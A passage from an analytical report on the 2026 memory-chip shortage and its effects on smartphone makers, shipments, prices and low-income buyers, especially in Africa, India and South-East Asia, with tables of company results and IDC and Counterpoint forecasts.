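Xiaomi is the best documented of the Chinese makers because it publishes separate results for its phone business. The table draws on Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) and *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The figures for both third quarters come from GeekRadar's *Xiaomi shipped 12.6 million fewer phones* (2026). The last column is calculated from the others.

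| Quarter | Phones shipped | Phone revenue | Average price | Gross margin | Gross profit per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q25 | 43.3 million | 46.0 billion yuan | 1,063 yuan | 11.1% | 118 yuan |
| 1Q26 | 33.8 million | 44.3 billion yuan | 1,310 yuan | 10.1% | 132 yuan |
| 2Q26 | 31.2 million | 42.1 billion yuan | 1,351 yuan | 8.5% | 115 yuan |
| 3Q26 | 30.7 million | 45.6 billion yuan | 1,486 yuan | 9.2% | 137 yuan |

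Xiaomi shipped 95.7 million phones in the first nine months of 2026, about 25% fewer than a year earlier, but its phone revenue fell by only 7%. In the third quarter, phone revenue was almost level with the year before. Xiaomi's gross margin on phones shrank that quarter, but the average phone was so much more expensive that gross profit per phone rose from 118 to 137 yuan. Total gross profit on phones still fell by about 18%, from 5.1 billion to 4.2 billion yuan.

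Much of the change in the average price comes from the mix of phones sold. Xiaomi shipped fewer low-end phones worldwide and a larger share of its phones in mainland China. In the second quarter, 32.1% of the phones it sold there cost 3,000 yuan (about $440) or more, which Xiaomi called a record. The company said its margin recovered between the second and third quarters because of a better mix in China, where it launched the expensive 18 Pro series in September.

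Xiaomi's explanation for its falling shipments changed during the year. For the first quarter, it cited the "optimization" of its product range and fewer shipments of mid-range and low-end phones, which sounds like a choice. For the second quarter, it repeated this and added weaker demand caused by rising component prices. Omdia reported that by the third quarter Xiaomi's shipments were down 20% in China and 28% in India. Omdia's analysts thought Xiaomi was putting its margin ahead of its sales volume.

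Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told investors in November that the company would not simply pass on its costs through higher prices. According to 杨 (2026), in *小米Q3财报出炉*, Lu wanted better products and a more expensive range to persuade customers to pay more, and aimed to keep the phone margin roughly stable. Xiaomi raised prices in April and August, and customers might see little difference between this approach and simply passing on costs.

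Xiaomi's 68% fall in net profit, to 3.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, is a bad measure of what the memory shortage did to its phone business. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to more expensive components and stronger competition. But phones account for only about 0.9 billion of a 4.3 billion yuan fall in gross profit. Revenue from electric cars fell by 20%, and the division that includes them made an operating loss of 3.4 billion yuan.

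Xiaomi can accept a thin margin on phones partly because it earns money from them later, through advertising and other internet services. These services had a gross margin of about 77% in the second quarter and brought in nearly 7 billion yuan of gross profit, almost twice as much as phones did. The number of people using its phones and tablets each month was still rising in September, when it reached 772 million. But shipping fewer cheap phones means fewer potential users of those services, and that loss will show up only gradually, as old phones wear out.

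Xiaomi had 52,509 full-time employees at the end of September, 3,722 fewer than a year earlier. Nearly half of the reduction was in research staff, although research spending rose by 2%. 杨 doesn't say how many of the lost jobs were in phones.

### Oppo, Realme and OnePlus

Oppo was among the first to plan for a bad year. In February Mochizuki cited a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that Oppo was cutting its 2026 shipment forecast by as much as 20%, while Xiaomi and Transsion were trimming theirs. None of the companies commented. Oppo's shipments fell by 17% in the second quarter and by 35% in the third. The forecast cut was measured from an unpublished target, not from the previous year's shipments, but unless Oppo had planned for rapid growth, even the reduced forecast was optimistic.

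Those figures include OnePlus and Realme, which once operated more independently. OnePlus was already part of Oppo. Realme began as an Oppo brand in 2018, became a separate company, and returned as a sub-brand at the start of 2026. Oppo can now buy memory for itself and Realme together, share parts between their models and cut duplicate costs. Realme had much to gain from this, since TechInsights had described it as heavily exposed to DRAM prices on the open market.

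IDC changed how it counts Oppo's phones after the merger with Realme. In October 2025, IDC ranked Vivo fifth in the world for the third quarter, with 28.8 million phones, so Oppo alone must have shipped no more than that. But the decline IDC reported a year later implies that Oppo shipped about 39 million in the same quarter of 2025. The additional 10 million or more are presumably Realme's. Because IDC now includes them in the 2025 figure too, the merger does not distort the 35% fall.

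The same change makes Oppo's 2025 total unsuitable as a baseline. IDC's preliminary count of 102 million phones for that year excludes Realme, so comparing it with Oppo's 2026 shipments makes the company's decline look much smaller than it was.

### Vivo, Honor and Transsion

Vivo does not publish accounts as Xiaomi does, so its shipments are the main evidence of how it is doing. IDC estimates that they fell 20% in the second quarter and 32% in the third. Omdia said in the third quarter that Vivo and Oppo were both still raising prices in their main markets. The higher prices made it harder for shops and distributors to plan how many phones to stock. Vivo shipped more phones than Oppo in 2025, but IDC now includes Realme in Oppo's count, and Vivo ships about a quarter fewer than the two combined.

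Honor is harder to follow because IDC includes it under "Others" in the worldwide table. It was part of Huawei until 2020, and the two now compete for many of the same Chinese customers, which is awkward for Honor in a year when Huawei has been holding its prices down. Counterpoint expected Honor, Vivo, Oppo and Xiaomi to grow faster than the market in 2028, when it thought phones would become more affordable, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026).

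Transsion, which sells Tecno, Infinix and itel phones, many of them in Africa, has probably suffered one of the largest falls in shipments. In the third quarter of 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest maker and shipped 29.2 million phones, almost 14% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026 it was no longer among the five largest, so it must have shipped fewer than Vivo's 19.1 million, a fall of more than a third.

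Omdia reported that the African market shrank by 39% over the same period. Its analysts thought people there still wanted phones, but makers had given up expansion to protect their margins. Xiaomi's share there rose from 9.2% in the first quarter to 10.9% in the second, even though its worldwide shipments were falling, so some of its competitors must have been cutting back faster.

In October, Jeronimo said Chinese makers had to choose between "protecting margins and defending volume". A maker with a strong range of phones above $200 can stop selling its cheap ones, but Transsion would lose much of its business by doing so.

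The fourth quarter may be worse. Luke Lin, an analyst at the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, expected Chinese brands to ship over 35% fewer phones than a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge clouds peak season*). In the third quarter, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo together shipped about 32% fewer. Lin expected the Chinese market to shrink by more than 13.5%, which suggests that Chinese brands' shipments will fall much more abroad than at home.

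Part of the expected fall comes from makers' rush to ship phones in late 2025, but the fall would probably be very large even without that rush.

### Apple

Apple had an advantage at the start of the shortage because it sold hardly any cheap phones and had secured memory early. IDC did not say for how long Apple had secured it or at what price. Jeronimo also credited the iPhone 17, which sold well in China and in rich countries, where people were keeping their phones longer but buying better ones. Counterpoint also cited instalment plans, customers' loyalty to Apple's other products and services, and better treatment by suppliers.

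IDC's forecast for Apple improved while its forecast for the whole market worsened. In February IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall by 8.1% in 2026. It reduced the expected fall to 5.2% in May and 1.3% in August. The December forecast, as reported by 凤凰网, has iPhone shipments falling by 2.8% to 247 million in 2027, which implies about 254 million in 2026, slightly more than in 2025. In November 2025 IDC had forecast a 4.2% fall for 2026, so Apple now looks set to do better than IDC had expected before it foresaw a deep memory crisis.

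Apple may have made some sales in 2026 that would otherwise have come in 2027. Omdia reported that shops and distributors stocked up on iPhones before the September price increase, which raises third-quarter shipments at the expense of later quarters. Counterpoint expected Apple's shipments to fall by 1% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, partly because many people had already replaced their phones. The basic iPhone 18, which Apple moved to 2027, should add to shipments that year.

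### Samsung

Samsung is the largest phone maker and one of the three largest memory makers, but it is not obvious how much this helps its phones. Suppose the memory for one phone costs Samsung $30 to make and sells for $100 on the market. If the chip division charges the phone division $30 instead of $100, the phone division makes $70 more and the chip division makes $70 less. Samsung as a whole gains nothing by putting the chips in a Galaxy instead of selling them to Xiaomi.

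The chip division therefore has good reason to charge close to the market price. Samsung's price increases suggest that it does. In South Korea, the Galaxy with the most storage went up the most, by 20%, and the phone division would have had little reason to raise it that much if it were getting its memory at cost. This evidence is indirect, and a company can also raise prices because its competitors have.

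Samsung's phone division seems to gain a safer supply of memory. IDC named secured memory, the Galaxy S26 and aggressive pricing as reasons Samsung could take mid-range customers from smaller Android makers. Omdia said the cheap and mid-range Galaxy A phones kept Samsung competitive in the third quarter as other Android brands ran short of memory. Counterpoint also pointed to Samsung's ability to make its own components, its wide range of phones and its long relationships with carriers and shops.

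Even so, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) describes the top brand, presumably Samsung, as outsourcing more of its production to cut costs. Samsung's shipments grew 8% in the second quarter but fell 6% in the third, and Counterpoint expected them to fall 1% for the year and 3% in 2027. It thought sales of expensive and folding phones would grow, but not enough to offset weaker sales of the Galaxy A series.

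If Apple and Samsung each ship 1% fewer phones in 2026 and the whole market shrinks by 13.9%, as Counterpoint forecast, the other makers' combined shipments will fall by about 22%.

### Huawei

Huawei is the main exception among the Chinese makers. In the third quarter its shipments in China rose 17.3%, while the Chinese market shrank 15.4% to 57.9 million phones, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). Counterpoint expected Huawei's shipments to grow 12% over the whole year.

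Huawei held or lowered the prices of its new phones and continued promotions on older ones. It also brought HarmonyOS, its own operating system, to entry-level phones. IDC said in May that this had worked particularly well in China's smaller cities, where Android phones had become too expensive for many people. Counterpoint attributed Huawei's resilience to its position in China, its access to Chinese components and the progress of its chip designer, HiSilicon. Other Chinese brands don't benefit much from those advantages, and they probably lost some customers to Huawei.

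IDC's full-year forecast for HarmonyOS phones works out to about 13 million a quarter. If Huawei shipped that many in China in the third quarter, the other makers' combined shipments there fell about 22% from a year earlier, compared with 15.4% for the whole market.

IDC forecasts shipments by operating system and has revised its HarmonyOS figures both up and down. The table's February column shows the figures IDC gave in May as its previous forecast. The December figures for iOS and HarmonyOS are calculated from the growth rates IDC gave for 2027.

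| IDC's forecast for 2026 | February | May | August | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phones | −12.9% | −13.9% | −16.7% | −14.0% |
| iOS | −8.1% | −5.2% | −1.3% | slightly up (254 million) |
| HarmonyOS | 42 million | 62 million | 51 million | about 52 million |

IDC cut its May forecast for Huawei in August, but still expected almost three times as many HarmonyOS phones as in 2025. Huawei's total shipments can't be growing nearly that fast if Counterpoint's 12% figure is right. The difference is probably because Huawei is moving phones from older software to HarmonyOS NEXT, the version that no longer relies on Android, and IDC counts only that version as HarmonyOS.

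This would also make Android's decline look worse than it is. In August IDC expected Android shipments to fall by 24.3%, from roughly 997 million to 755 million. If the 51 million HarmonyOS phones in that forecast are all the phones Huawei ships in 2026, and its total is up 12%, then Huawei shipped about 28 million phones with older software in 2025. Without those phones, the other Android makers' shipments fall by about 22%, so Huawei's change of software would account for more than a tenth of the apparent loss.

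The table also helps explain why IDC's total for 2026 was nearly the same in December as in February. Over that time IDC raised its forecast for iPhones by about 24 million and for HarmonyOS phones by about 10 million, so it must have cut its Android forecast by around 40 million. The earlier forecast was much too low for Apple and too high for most of its competitors.

Huawei won many customers in 2026 by holding prices down, but it still needs memory to serve them, and its growth may not last. IDC expects HarmonyOS shipments to fall 11.6% in 2027, to 46 million, and Counterpoint also expected a decline for Huawei because of high prices and limited supplies.

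### Which makers have left

IDC predicted in February that smaller makers would exit. By then Meizu, a small Chinese brand, was already in trouble. It cancelled its 22 Air in January 2026, blaming the rising price of memory, and in late February it suspended development of its own new phones for China. The stated cause, memory, is believable for a company that buys so little of it, but Meizu had been weak for years. In February 2024 it announced that it would stop making conventional smartphones, then reversed that decision.

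The Taiwanese computer maker Asus also stopped releasing new phones. In January 2026 its chairman, Jonney Shih, said the company would add no new models for the time being and would focus on AI products such as robots. Asus sold few phones, mostly expensive ones and gaming models, unlike the cheap brands that memory prices made unprofitable. The shortage may have made staying in the market less attractive, but the company's stated reason was a change of strategy.

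Realme's return to Oppo is the clearest merger. The companies presented it as a way to combine resources, and memory prices may have made that more urgent. Realme phones remain on sale, so customers might not notice the change.

All three decisions date from the first two months of 2026. They fit IDC's prediction but can't confirm it, since two were public weeks before IDC made it and the third followed soon after. They also aren't a full list of exits, since a small brand can disappear without an announcement.

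According to IDC, makers outside the top five shipped about 32% fewer phones in the third quarter than a year earlier, and their share fell from 29% to 25%. IDC had predicted this consolidation, but combined shipments from Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo also fell by about 32%, and their share fell from 34% to 30%. In Omdia's figures, the smaller makers' shipments fell by about 26%, a smaller decline than for those three.

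Part of the reason is that "Others" includes Huawei. If Huawei shipped 13 million phones in the quarter, the other makers in that category together shipped nearly 40% fewer than a year before. Some of them must be close to the point where making phones is no longer worthwhile. But a company can lose 40% of its shipments and stay open, especially if it has a larger parent company or enough savings to cover its losses for a while.

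Many makers are leaving parts of the market. Omdia found that makers of mass-market phones were concentrating on profitable countries and offering fewer versions. Counterpoint's analysts expected the Chinese makers to withdraw from more of their less profitable markets in 2027. In November the analysts still considered an industry shake-out the most likely outcome, with small makers and marginal product lines most at risk.

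Some of the first businesses to close may be contract manufacturers and independent phone shops rather than phone brands. Counterpoint reported that contract manufacturers, which design or assemble phones for other brands, were using much less of their capacity, and that several had reduced that capacity after large Android makers cut their orders. Omdia's Amber Liu warned that independent phone shops could go out of business because their stock was selling more slowly and they earned less on it.

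The pressure on makers of Android phones will probably increase. IDC expects Android shipments to fall by another 15.8% in 2027, to 660 million. That drop of about 124 million phones is more than Xiaomi is likely to ship in 2026 if its fourth quarter is as bad as DIGITIMES expects for Chinese brands.

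## Buyers of the cheapest phones

Most of the phones that Android makers have stopped shipping are cheap ones, and Africa depends on them more than any other region does. According to IDC, phones under $150 made up nearly 60% of African shipments in 2025 and 30% of Indian ones. The world average was 29%. Phones under $100 still accounted for 30% of African shipments in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1–8% in other regions, according to Le360's *Africa’s low-cost smartphone market comes under pressure as memory costs surge* (2026).

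Many of these buyers are getting their first smartphone, and in much of Africa people pay the full price in cash, as Tech-ish (2026), a Kenyan technology site, reported. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, found that the median entry-level smartphone in low- and middle-income countries cost $54 in 2024, just under 16% of an average monthly income (TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*).

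In sub-Saharan Africa the median price was only about $39, but that was 26% of monthly GDP per person, according to GSMA figures in 凤凰网's *暴跌40%！全球最惨手机市场诞生* (2026), a Chinese news report. This implies a monthly GDP per person of about $150, so a $100 phone would cost two-thirds of it.

### The collapse of the tier under $100

IDC's worldwide count of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, while the whole market fell by about 7%. The gap is similar in the regional figures.

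| Region | Quarter | All smartphones | Phones under $100 | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1Q26 | −4.1% | −59% | IDC |
| India | 2Q26 | −11.1% | −74.3% | IDC |
| Africa | 2Q26 | −7% | −34% | Omdia |
| Africa | 3Q26 | −40% | nearly −70% | Omdia |

The Indian figures, from IDC (2026) and IDC's *India's Smartphone Shipments Fall 11.1% in Q2 2026* (2026), imply that shipments of phones under $100 fell from about 5.8 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.5 million a year later. That 4.3 million drop is slightly larger than the fall in the whole Indian market, so shipments of all other phones rose a little.

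IDC said that Indian buyers priced out of the lowest tier had moved "decisively" to phones at $400–600, where shipments rose 60%. Few people looking for a $90 phone can have bought one for $400. It is more likely that buyers moved up one tier at a time, or that rising prices moved the phones themselves up a tier. Shipments at $100–200 were flat, which could mean that about as many phones moved into that tier from below as moved from it to the one above.

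Indian makers of cheap phones also went back to 4G models because entry-level 5G phones had become too expensive. IDC considered this a stopgap that would last until the stock ran out.

Africa's market held up longer. In the second quarter, its shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 3 million (Cyprus Mail, *Africa's smartphone market suffers first decline in three years*, 2026), but South Africa's total shipments grew by 17% (ITWeb, *SA bucks Africa's smartphone market downturn*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the continent's shipments fell to 13.7 million, from 22.8 million a year earlier. 凤凰网 reported falls of 47% in Nigeria, 41% in Egypt, 35% in Kenya and 20% in South Africa.

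Part of Africa's fall reflects an unusually good 2025. In the third quarter of that year, African shipments grew by 24%, and shipments of phones under $100 grew by 57%. Compared with the third quarter of 2024, the whole market was therefore down by about 25% and the cheapest tier by about half. The memory shortage and currency conditions both contributed. A steadier currency had encouraged imports into Nigeria in 2025, but in 2026 importers were short of dollars.

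The trackers can disagree about Africa. For the first quarter of 2026, Omdia reported growth of 3% (Arabian Reseller), while Counterpoint Research reported a fall of 12% (Davison, 2026, *Memory crisis weighs on Africa's smartphone market*). A small change in one quarter therefore means little, but a 40% change is much larger than the 15-point gap between these estimates.

In South-East Asia, shipments fell by 23% in the second quarter, to the lowest level since 2014 (Telecompaper's *SEA smartphone shipments plunge 23% in Q2 to a 12-year low*), and by 36% in the third. Oppo stopped offering phones under $100 there, and its new entry-level model, the A6c 4G, starts at about $140 in most of the region. Omdia analyst Sheng Win Chow blamed supply more than demand. Chow said makers could still offer phones in almost every price tier above $100, but not with as much memory as before at the same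 price (中央社's *Omdia：2026年第三季記憶體供應約束加劇，東南亞智慧型手機出貨量較去年同期下降36%* (2026)).

Total spending in South-East Asia fell by only 1% from a year earlier, because the average price rose by 53%. In Africa the average price rose by about 41%, to $222, and total spending fell by 15%. African buyers seem to have been more likely than South-East Asian buyers to drop out of the market instead of paying more.

### Why North America loses less

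In February Popal and Jeronimo expected shipments in the Middle East and Africa to fall by 20.6% in 2026, the steepest fall of any region. In May IDC revised its forecast to a 23% fall, compared with 6.3% in North America. The table compares the May forecasts with third-quarter results from 凤凰网 and, for the Middle East, Telecompaper's *Middle East smartphone shipments drop 29% in Q3*.

| Region | IDC's May forecast for 2026 | Change in 3Q26 |
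|---|---|---|
| Middle East and Africa | −23% | Africa −40%, Middle East −29% (Omdia) |
| Central and Eastern Europe | −19% | all of Europe −18% (Counterpoint) |
| Asia-Pacific without Japan and China | −14% | South-East Asia −36%, India −26% (Omdia) |
| China | −13% | −12% (Omdia) |
| North America | −6.3% | United States −9% (Counterpoint) |

The May forecasts now look too optimistic for the poorer regions, though only one quarter's results support this. In August IDC expected emerging markets as a group to fall by more than 20%. Omdia instead eased its forecast for Africa's fall in 2026 from up to 28% in May to 26% in August and 23% in November, with a further 25% fall in 2027. Given the results so far, a 23% fall for 2026 still requires a fourth quarter about as bad as the third.

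Much of the gap between regions comes from the price tiers of the phones sold there. In North America most phones cost more than $800, and Apple's $100 increase added only 9% to the price of an iPhone 18 Pro. Omdia estimated an extra $56 for memory in the cheapest phones, which would make a $75 phone 75% more expensive.

Four in five African smartphones cost less than $200 in 2025, according to TechCabal (2026). In December, IDC forecast that the worldwide market for phones below $200 would shrink by 66% by 2027, while the market above $200 would grow by 5%. If Africa followed the same pattern, its smartphone market would shrink by 52%. Omdia's two annual forecasts for Africa compound to a 42% decline, so by this rough estimate the large share of cheap phones is enough to account for all of it.

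Credit also helps by spreading a price increase over many months, though its effect is hard to separate from that of income. In South Africa, where many people buy phones on contract, the market shrank at half the continent's rate in the third quarter, but South Africans are also richer than most Africans. Kenya has a well-developed market for phone loans, according to Tech-ish, but shipments of phones under $150 fell by 44% there.

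### What buyers can do instead

IDC predicted in February that people would keep their phones longer, buy used ones or return to feature phones, which have buttons and few or no apps. Borrowing is a fourth option. So far, published sales figures support only the return to feature phones.

FDM CCS Insight said in August that consumers were delaying upgrades (Mobile News), and Upasana Joshi of IDC said of Indian buyers that "people are simply waiting longer to buy". Falling shipments fit that explanation. If the number of phone users stays constant, then:

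years each phone lasts = users ÷ phones sold per year

A 23% fall in sales would lengthen a three-year replacement cycle to 3.9 years. This assumes that everyone who didn't buy a new phone kept their old one, but some will have bought used phones or given up smartphones.

IDC wrote in February that sales of affordable used phones were "already accelerating", without giving a figure. But by August its Indian analysts saw a risk that entry-level buyers would put off buying altogether instead of trading up or buying second-hand. Supply may also be a problem, because a used phone reaches the market only when its first owner replaces it. If people in richer countries keep their phones longer, fewer used phones will be available just as more people want them.

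Lenders and operators are expanding credit. Vodacom, a South African operator, now offers phone loans to prepaid customers in all its African markets, and Omdia said "buy now, pay later" services helped South-East Asian buyers. But credit seems to have helped buyers of mid-range phones more than people who used to buy the cheapest ones. The clearest evidence comes from Honor, which concentrates on phones above $300. Its African shipments doubled in the first quarter, partly because of contracts and loans in South Africa (Arabian Reseller).

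Feature-phone shipments in Africa rose by 27% in the third quarter, according to Omdia figures in 凤凰网. This reverses a recent trend. Smartphones first outsold feature phones in Africa in early 2024, and at the time IDC (2024) expected feature phones to decline gradually. Feature phones have an advantage in a shortage because they need very little memory.

The 27% increase in feature phones doesn't show how many people gave up a smartphone, since some of the buyers may never have had one. It probably doesn't account for most of the drop in smartphones either. If Africans bought 15 million feature phones in the third quarter of 2025, which is a guess, the increase was about 4 million, while smartphones fell by 9.1 million.

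### Internet access

A phone is the main way to get online in many poor countries, so the shortage could slow or even reverse the growth in internet use. Among people in low- and middle-income countries who knew about mobile internet but didn't use it, the price of a handset was already the most common reason given, according to GSMA's *Breaking barriers handset affordability* (2025). GSMA estimated that $20 phones could bring up to 2.06 billion more people online.

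The GSMA also estimates that closing the "usage gap", meaning people who live within reach of a mobile internet signal but don't use it, could add $3.5 trillion to the GDP of low- and middle-income countries between 2023 and 2030, including about $625 billion in sub-Saharan Africa. These figures come from a model, and the operators that the GSMA represents would profit from the new customers. The finding about handset prices is firmer because it rests on face-to-face surveys, which the GSMA has conducted in 30 countries since 2017, including 15 in 2024 (GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025)).

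Those surveys took place before the shortage, so they can't show how many people it has kept offline. The number of internet users will change more slowly than phone shipments, because most old phones still work. People who have never owned a smartphone are likely to feel the effect first.

In March 2026 the GSMA, six African operators and several phone makers agreed to test cheap 4G smartphones in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda (GSMA, *Pioneering affordable access in Africa*, 2026). They were aiming for a price of around $40, but Notebookcheck thought more expensive memory and import taxes would make that harder to reach. By the third quarter, that price looked impossible for a phone with the usual amount of memory, which Omdia estimated would cost $70. At that rate, even half as much memory would take up most of the $40.

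### Tax cuts

Taxes add more than 30% to the price of entry-level phones in some countries, and the GSMA wants governments to cut them. South Africa abolished a 9% excise duty on phones under 2,500 rand (about $150) in 2025, and retail prices fell. By late March, none of the six countries in the trial had promised a similar cut, according to NTU in Singapore (2026). Morocco later lowered its import duty on smartphones from 17.5% to 2.5%, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

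Such cuts are useful but small next to the rise in memory prices. For a phone that costs $80 to import, Morocco's cut saves $12, about a fifth of the extra $56 for memory. Even abolishing a 30% tax on a phone that sells for $100 would save only $23.

### Whether phones under $100 will return

In May IDC elaborated on its claim that phones under $100 are permanently uneconomical, saying they would remain unviable even after the shortage stabilises in 2028 because memory prices would settle above their 2025 level. But that alone doesn't rule out a $99 phone. How far memory prices must fall for a phone to be viable depends on the phone's price.

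Suppose that a third of the retail price covers assembly, transport, tax, the shop's share and the maker's profit, as in the earlier example of a $150 phone. If the parts other than memory cost $25, the maker can spend the rest of the price on memory.

| Retail price | Left for memory | Fall needed from $70 |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | $41 | 41% |
| $75 | $25 | 64% |
| $50 | $8 | 88% |

A $99 phone would be viable again even with memory at almost three times its 2025 cost of $14. A $50 phone would need memory to be cheaper than it was before the shortage, or cheaper parts throughout. The $25 figure is still a guess, but the claim that phones in this tier are "permanently" unviable is much easier to defend for the cheapest models than for those near $99.

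Makers could bring some phones back sooner by fitting less memory. In this example, halving the memory would cut its cost to $35 and already make a $99 phone possible, although a maker with limited supplies might still earn more by using the chips in better models. Some phones under $100 have stayed on sale throughout the shortage, including about 1.5 million shipped in India in the second quarter. A phone with so little memory may run many apps badly, and at that price it has to compete with used phones.

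Chinese memory suppliers are a weaker reason for optimism, and IDC expected little relief from them. By August, Samsung, like Apple, was reportedly considering Chinese memory (Liang, 2026, *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments*). If both companies buy it, makers of cheap phones will have to compete with much richer customers for the supply they were counting on.

If memory gets substantially cheaper, some maker will probably try to sell a $99 phone again. Weak demand is unlikely to prevent it, since the tier grew by 18% in India in 2025 (Rampal and Joshi, 2026). Someone who used to pay $39 would still be paying two and a half times as much.

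## How the forecasts have fared and when prices may ease

IDC published five forecasts for 2026 between December 2025 and December 2026, each with a higher average price than the last. IDC calls the first its November 2025 forecast. The August figure for 2027 comes from adding back the 72 million phones that IDC later cut from its forecast.

| IDC forecast | Shipments, 2026 | Average price, 2026 | Market value, 2026 | Shipments, 2027 | Shipments, 2028 |
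|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | $465 | $579 billion | – | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | $574 billion | +1.9% | +5.2% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | $600 billion | −1.1% | +5.5% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | $613 billion | about −3% | – |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | $586 | $639 billion | −12.6% | +3.1% |

IDC's February forecast was close on volume. Its December figure for 2026 is 1,090 million phones, according to Baburajan, 8 million fewer than it expected in February. This was partly luck, because IDC had underestimated Apple and Huawei by about as much as it overestimated most other makers. The forecast was further off on price. The average phone now looks likely to cost 12% more than the record $523 IDC predicted, and buyers will spend about $65 billion more than it expected.

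IDC's forecast of a recovery in 2027 was far too optimistic. In February it expected shipments to grow to about 1,119 million that year, but its December forecast is 953 million. The difference of 166 million is slightly larger than the entire fall it had originally forecast for 2026. IDC now expects shipments to rise by only 29 million in 2028, after falling by 314 million over the previous two years.

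IDC has also pushed back its date for relief. In February Popal and Jeronimo expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027. Two weeks later, Ubrani and Reith (2026), who follow PCs and tablets for IDC, wrote that shortages would "persist well into 2027". In May IDC expected the shortage to stabilise in 2028, and by December it expected no meaningful relief before the second half of 2028. The date slipped by at least a year in a little over nine months, so it would be unwise to plan around the latest one.

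Between August and December, IDC raised its 2026 forecast by about 35 million phones and cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million. Its combined forecast for the two years fell by less than 2%, from about 2,080 million to 2,043 million. Up to half of the 2027 cut could be phones that makers are shipping earlier than IDC had assumed.

### The third quarter and unsold phones

Shipments fell by 22.0% in the third quarter, less than the 27.2% fall that IDC had forecast in August for the second half as a whole. The August forecast could still prove right, but shipments would have to fall by about 32% in the fourth quarter, and the December forecast implies a fall of only about 22%.

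| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 327 million | 336 million | 663 million |
| 2026, to match the August forecast | 255 million (actual) | 228 million (−32%) | 483 million (−27%) |
| 2026, to match the December forecast | 255 million (actual) | 263 million (−22%) | 518 million (−22%) |

Shipments may also overstate demand. In October, Kiranjeet Kaur of IDC warned that the extra phones some makers were building before parts became scarcer could pile up unsold if demand stayed weak. The 35 million phones that IDC added to its 2026 forecast equal less than two weeks of worldwide sales, so a fairly small build-up of unsold phones could account for the whole increase.

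The evidence for such a build-up is mixed. According to 凤凰网, Chinese shoppers bought 22% fewer smartphones during the Double 11 sales than a year before, whereas shipments in China had fallen by 15.4% in the third quarter. The periods differ, but sales would be expected to fall faster than shipments if makers were sending out more phones than shops could sell. According to a TrendForce analysis from 30 November, cited by Baburajan, Samsung was cutting production because its flagship phones had piled up. But IT之家 reported that Counterpoint Research had found stocks running low in some regions. There may be too many of certain phones in certain countries without a worldwide glut.

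Any surplus would reduce shipments in early 2027, while shops sell what they already have. But even without one, 2027 shipments would fall below the 2026 total if the market stayed at its late-2026 level. In 2025 makers shipped 52% of the year's phones in the second half. If that is the normal seasonal share, the 518 million phones in the December forecast for the second half of 2026 correspond to an annual rate of about 990 million, 9% below the 2026 total. That drop is nearly three-quarters of the 12.6% fall that IDC forecasts for 2027.

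### Other forecasters

In February, Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 was within half a percentage point of IDC's. The two were even closer on 25 November, when Counterpoint expected a fall of 13.9%, a week before IDC published its 14.0%. (Baburajan gives Counterpoint's forecast as a 15% fall, including 36% for phones under $99, but this probably comes from a different report.)

The forecasts were furthest apart in the summer. Handset makers told DIGITIMES in July to expect a single-digit fall for the year. In August, FDM CCS Insight forecast a 12% fall and IDC revised its forecast to 16.7%. IDC has since moved more than halfway towards 12%. On IDC's counts, a 12% fall for the year would now require a fourth quarter only about 14% below the previous year's. A single-digit fall would require a fourth quarter no more than about 7% below.

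A gap of a percentage point or two between firms may mean little, since Omdia and IDC differed by that much over the third quarter only because their 2025 counts differed. TrendForce forecasts how many phones factories will produce, which can differ from shipments in a year when companies are changing their inventory levels.

Counterpoint and IDC agree about 2026 but not about what comes next. The last column compounds each set of forecasts.

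| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, February | −12.9% | +1.9% | +5.2% | −7% |
| IDC, May | −13.9% | −1.1% | +5.5% | −10% |
| Counterpoint, November | −13.9% | −6% | +6% | −14% |
| IDC, December | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% | −22% |

In late 2026, smartphones are already selling at an annual rate about 9% below the year's total, so Counterpoint's forecast of a 6% fall in 2027 implies a slight recovery during that year. IDC's forecast of a 12.6% fall implies a further decline. Counterpoint had also been too optimistic. Its principal analyst, Yang Wang, said that the industry had expected 2026 to be the bottom of the cycle but that memory supply had stayed tighter than anticipated (IANS, *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026*, 2026).

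### Slower rises are not lower prices

TrendForce expects memory prices to fall before IDC expects any relief. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the memory makers' own. For much of 2027, however, TrendForce expects prices to keep rising, but more slowly. At a roadshow in Seoul on 18 November, it gave a range for each quarter's change in general-purpose DRAM prices, EconoTimes reported. The last column of the table compounds these quarterly changes.

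| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Price if 4Q26 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1Q27 | +5–10% | 105–110 |
| 2Q27 | +3–8% | 108–119 |
| 3Q27 | 0–5% | 108–125 |
| 4Q27 | 0–5% | 108–131 |

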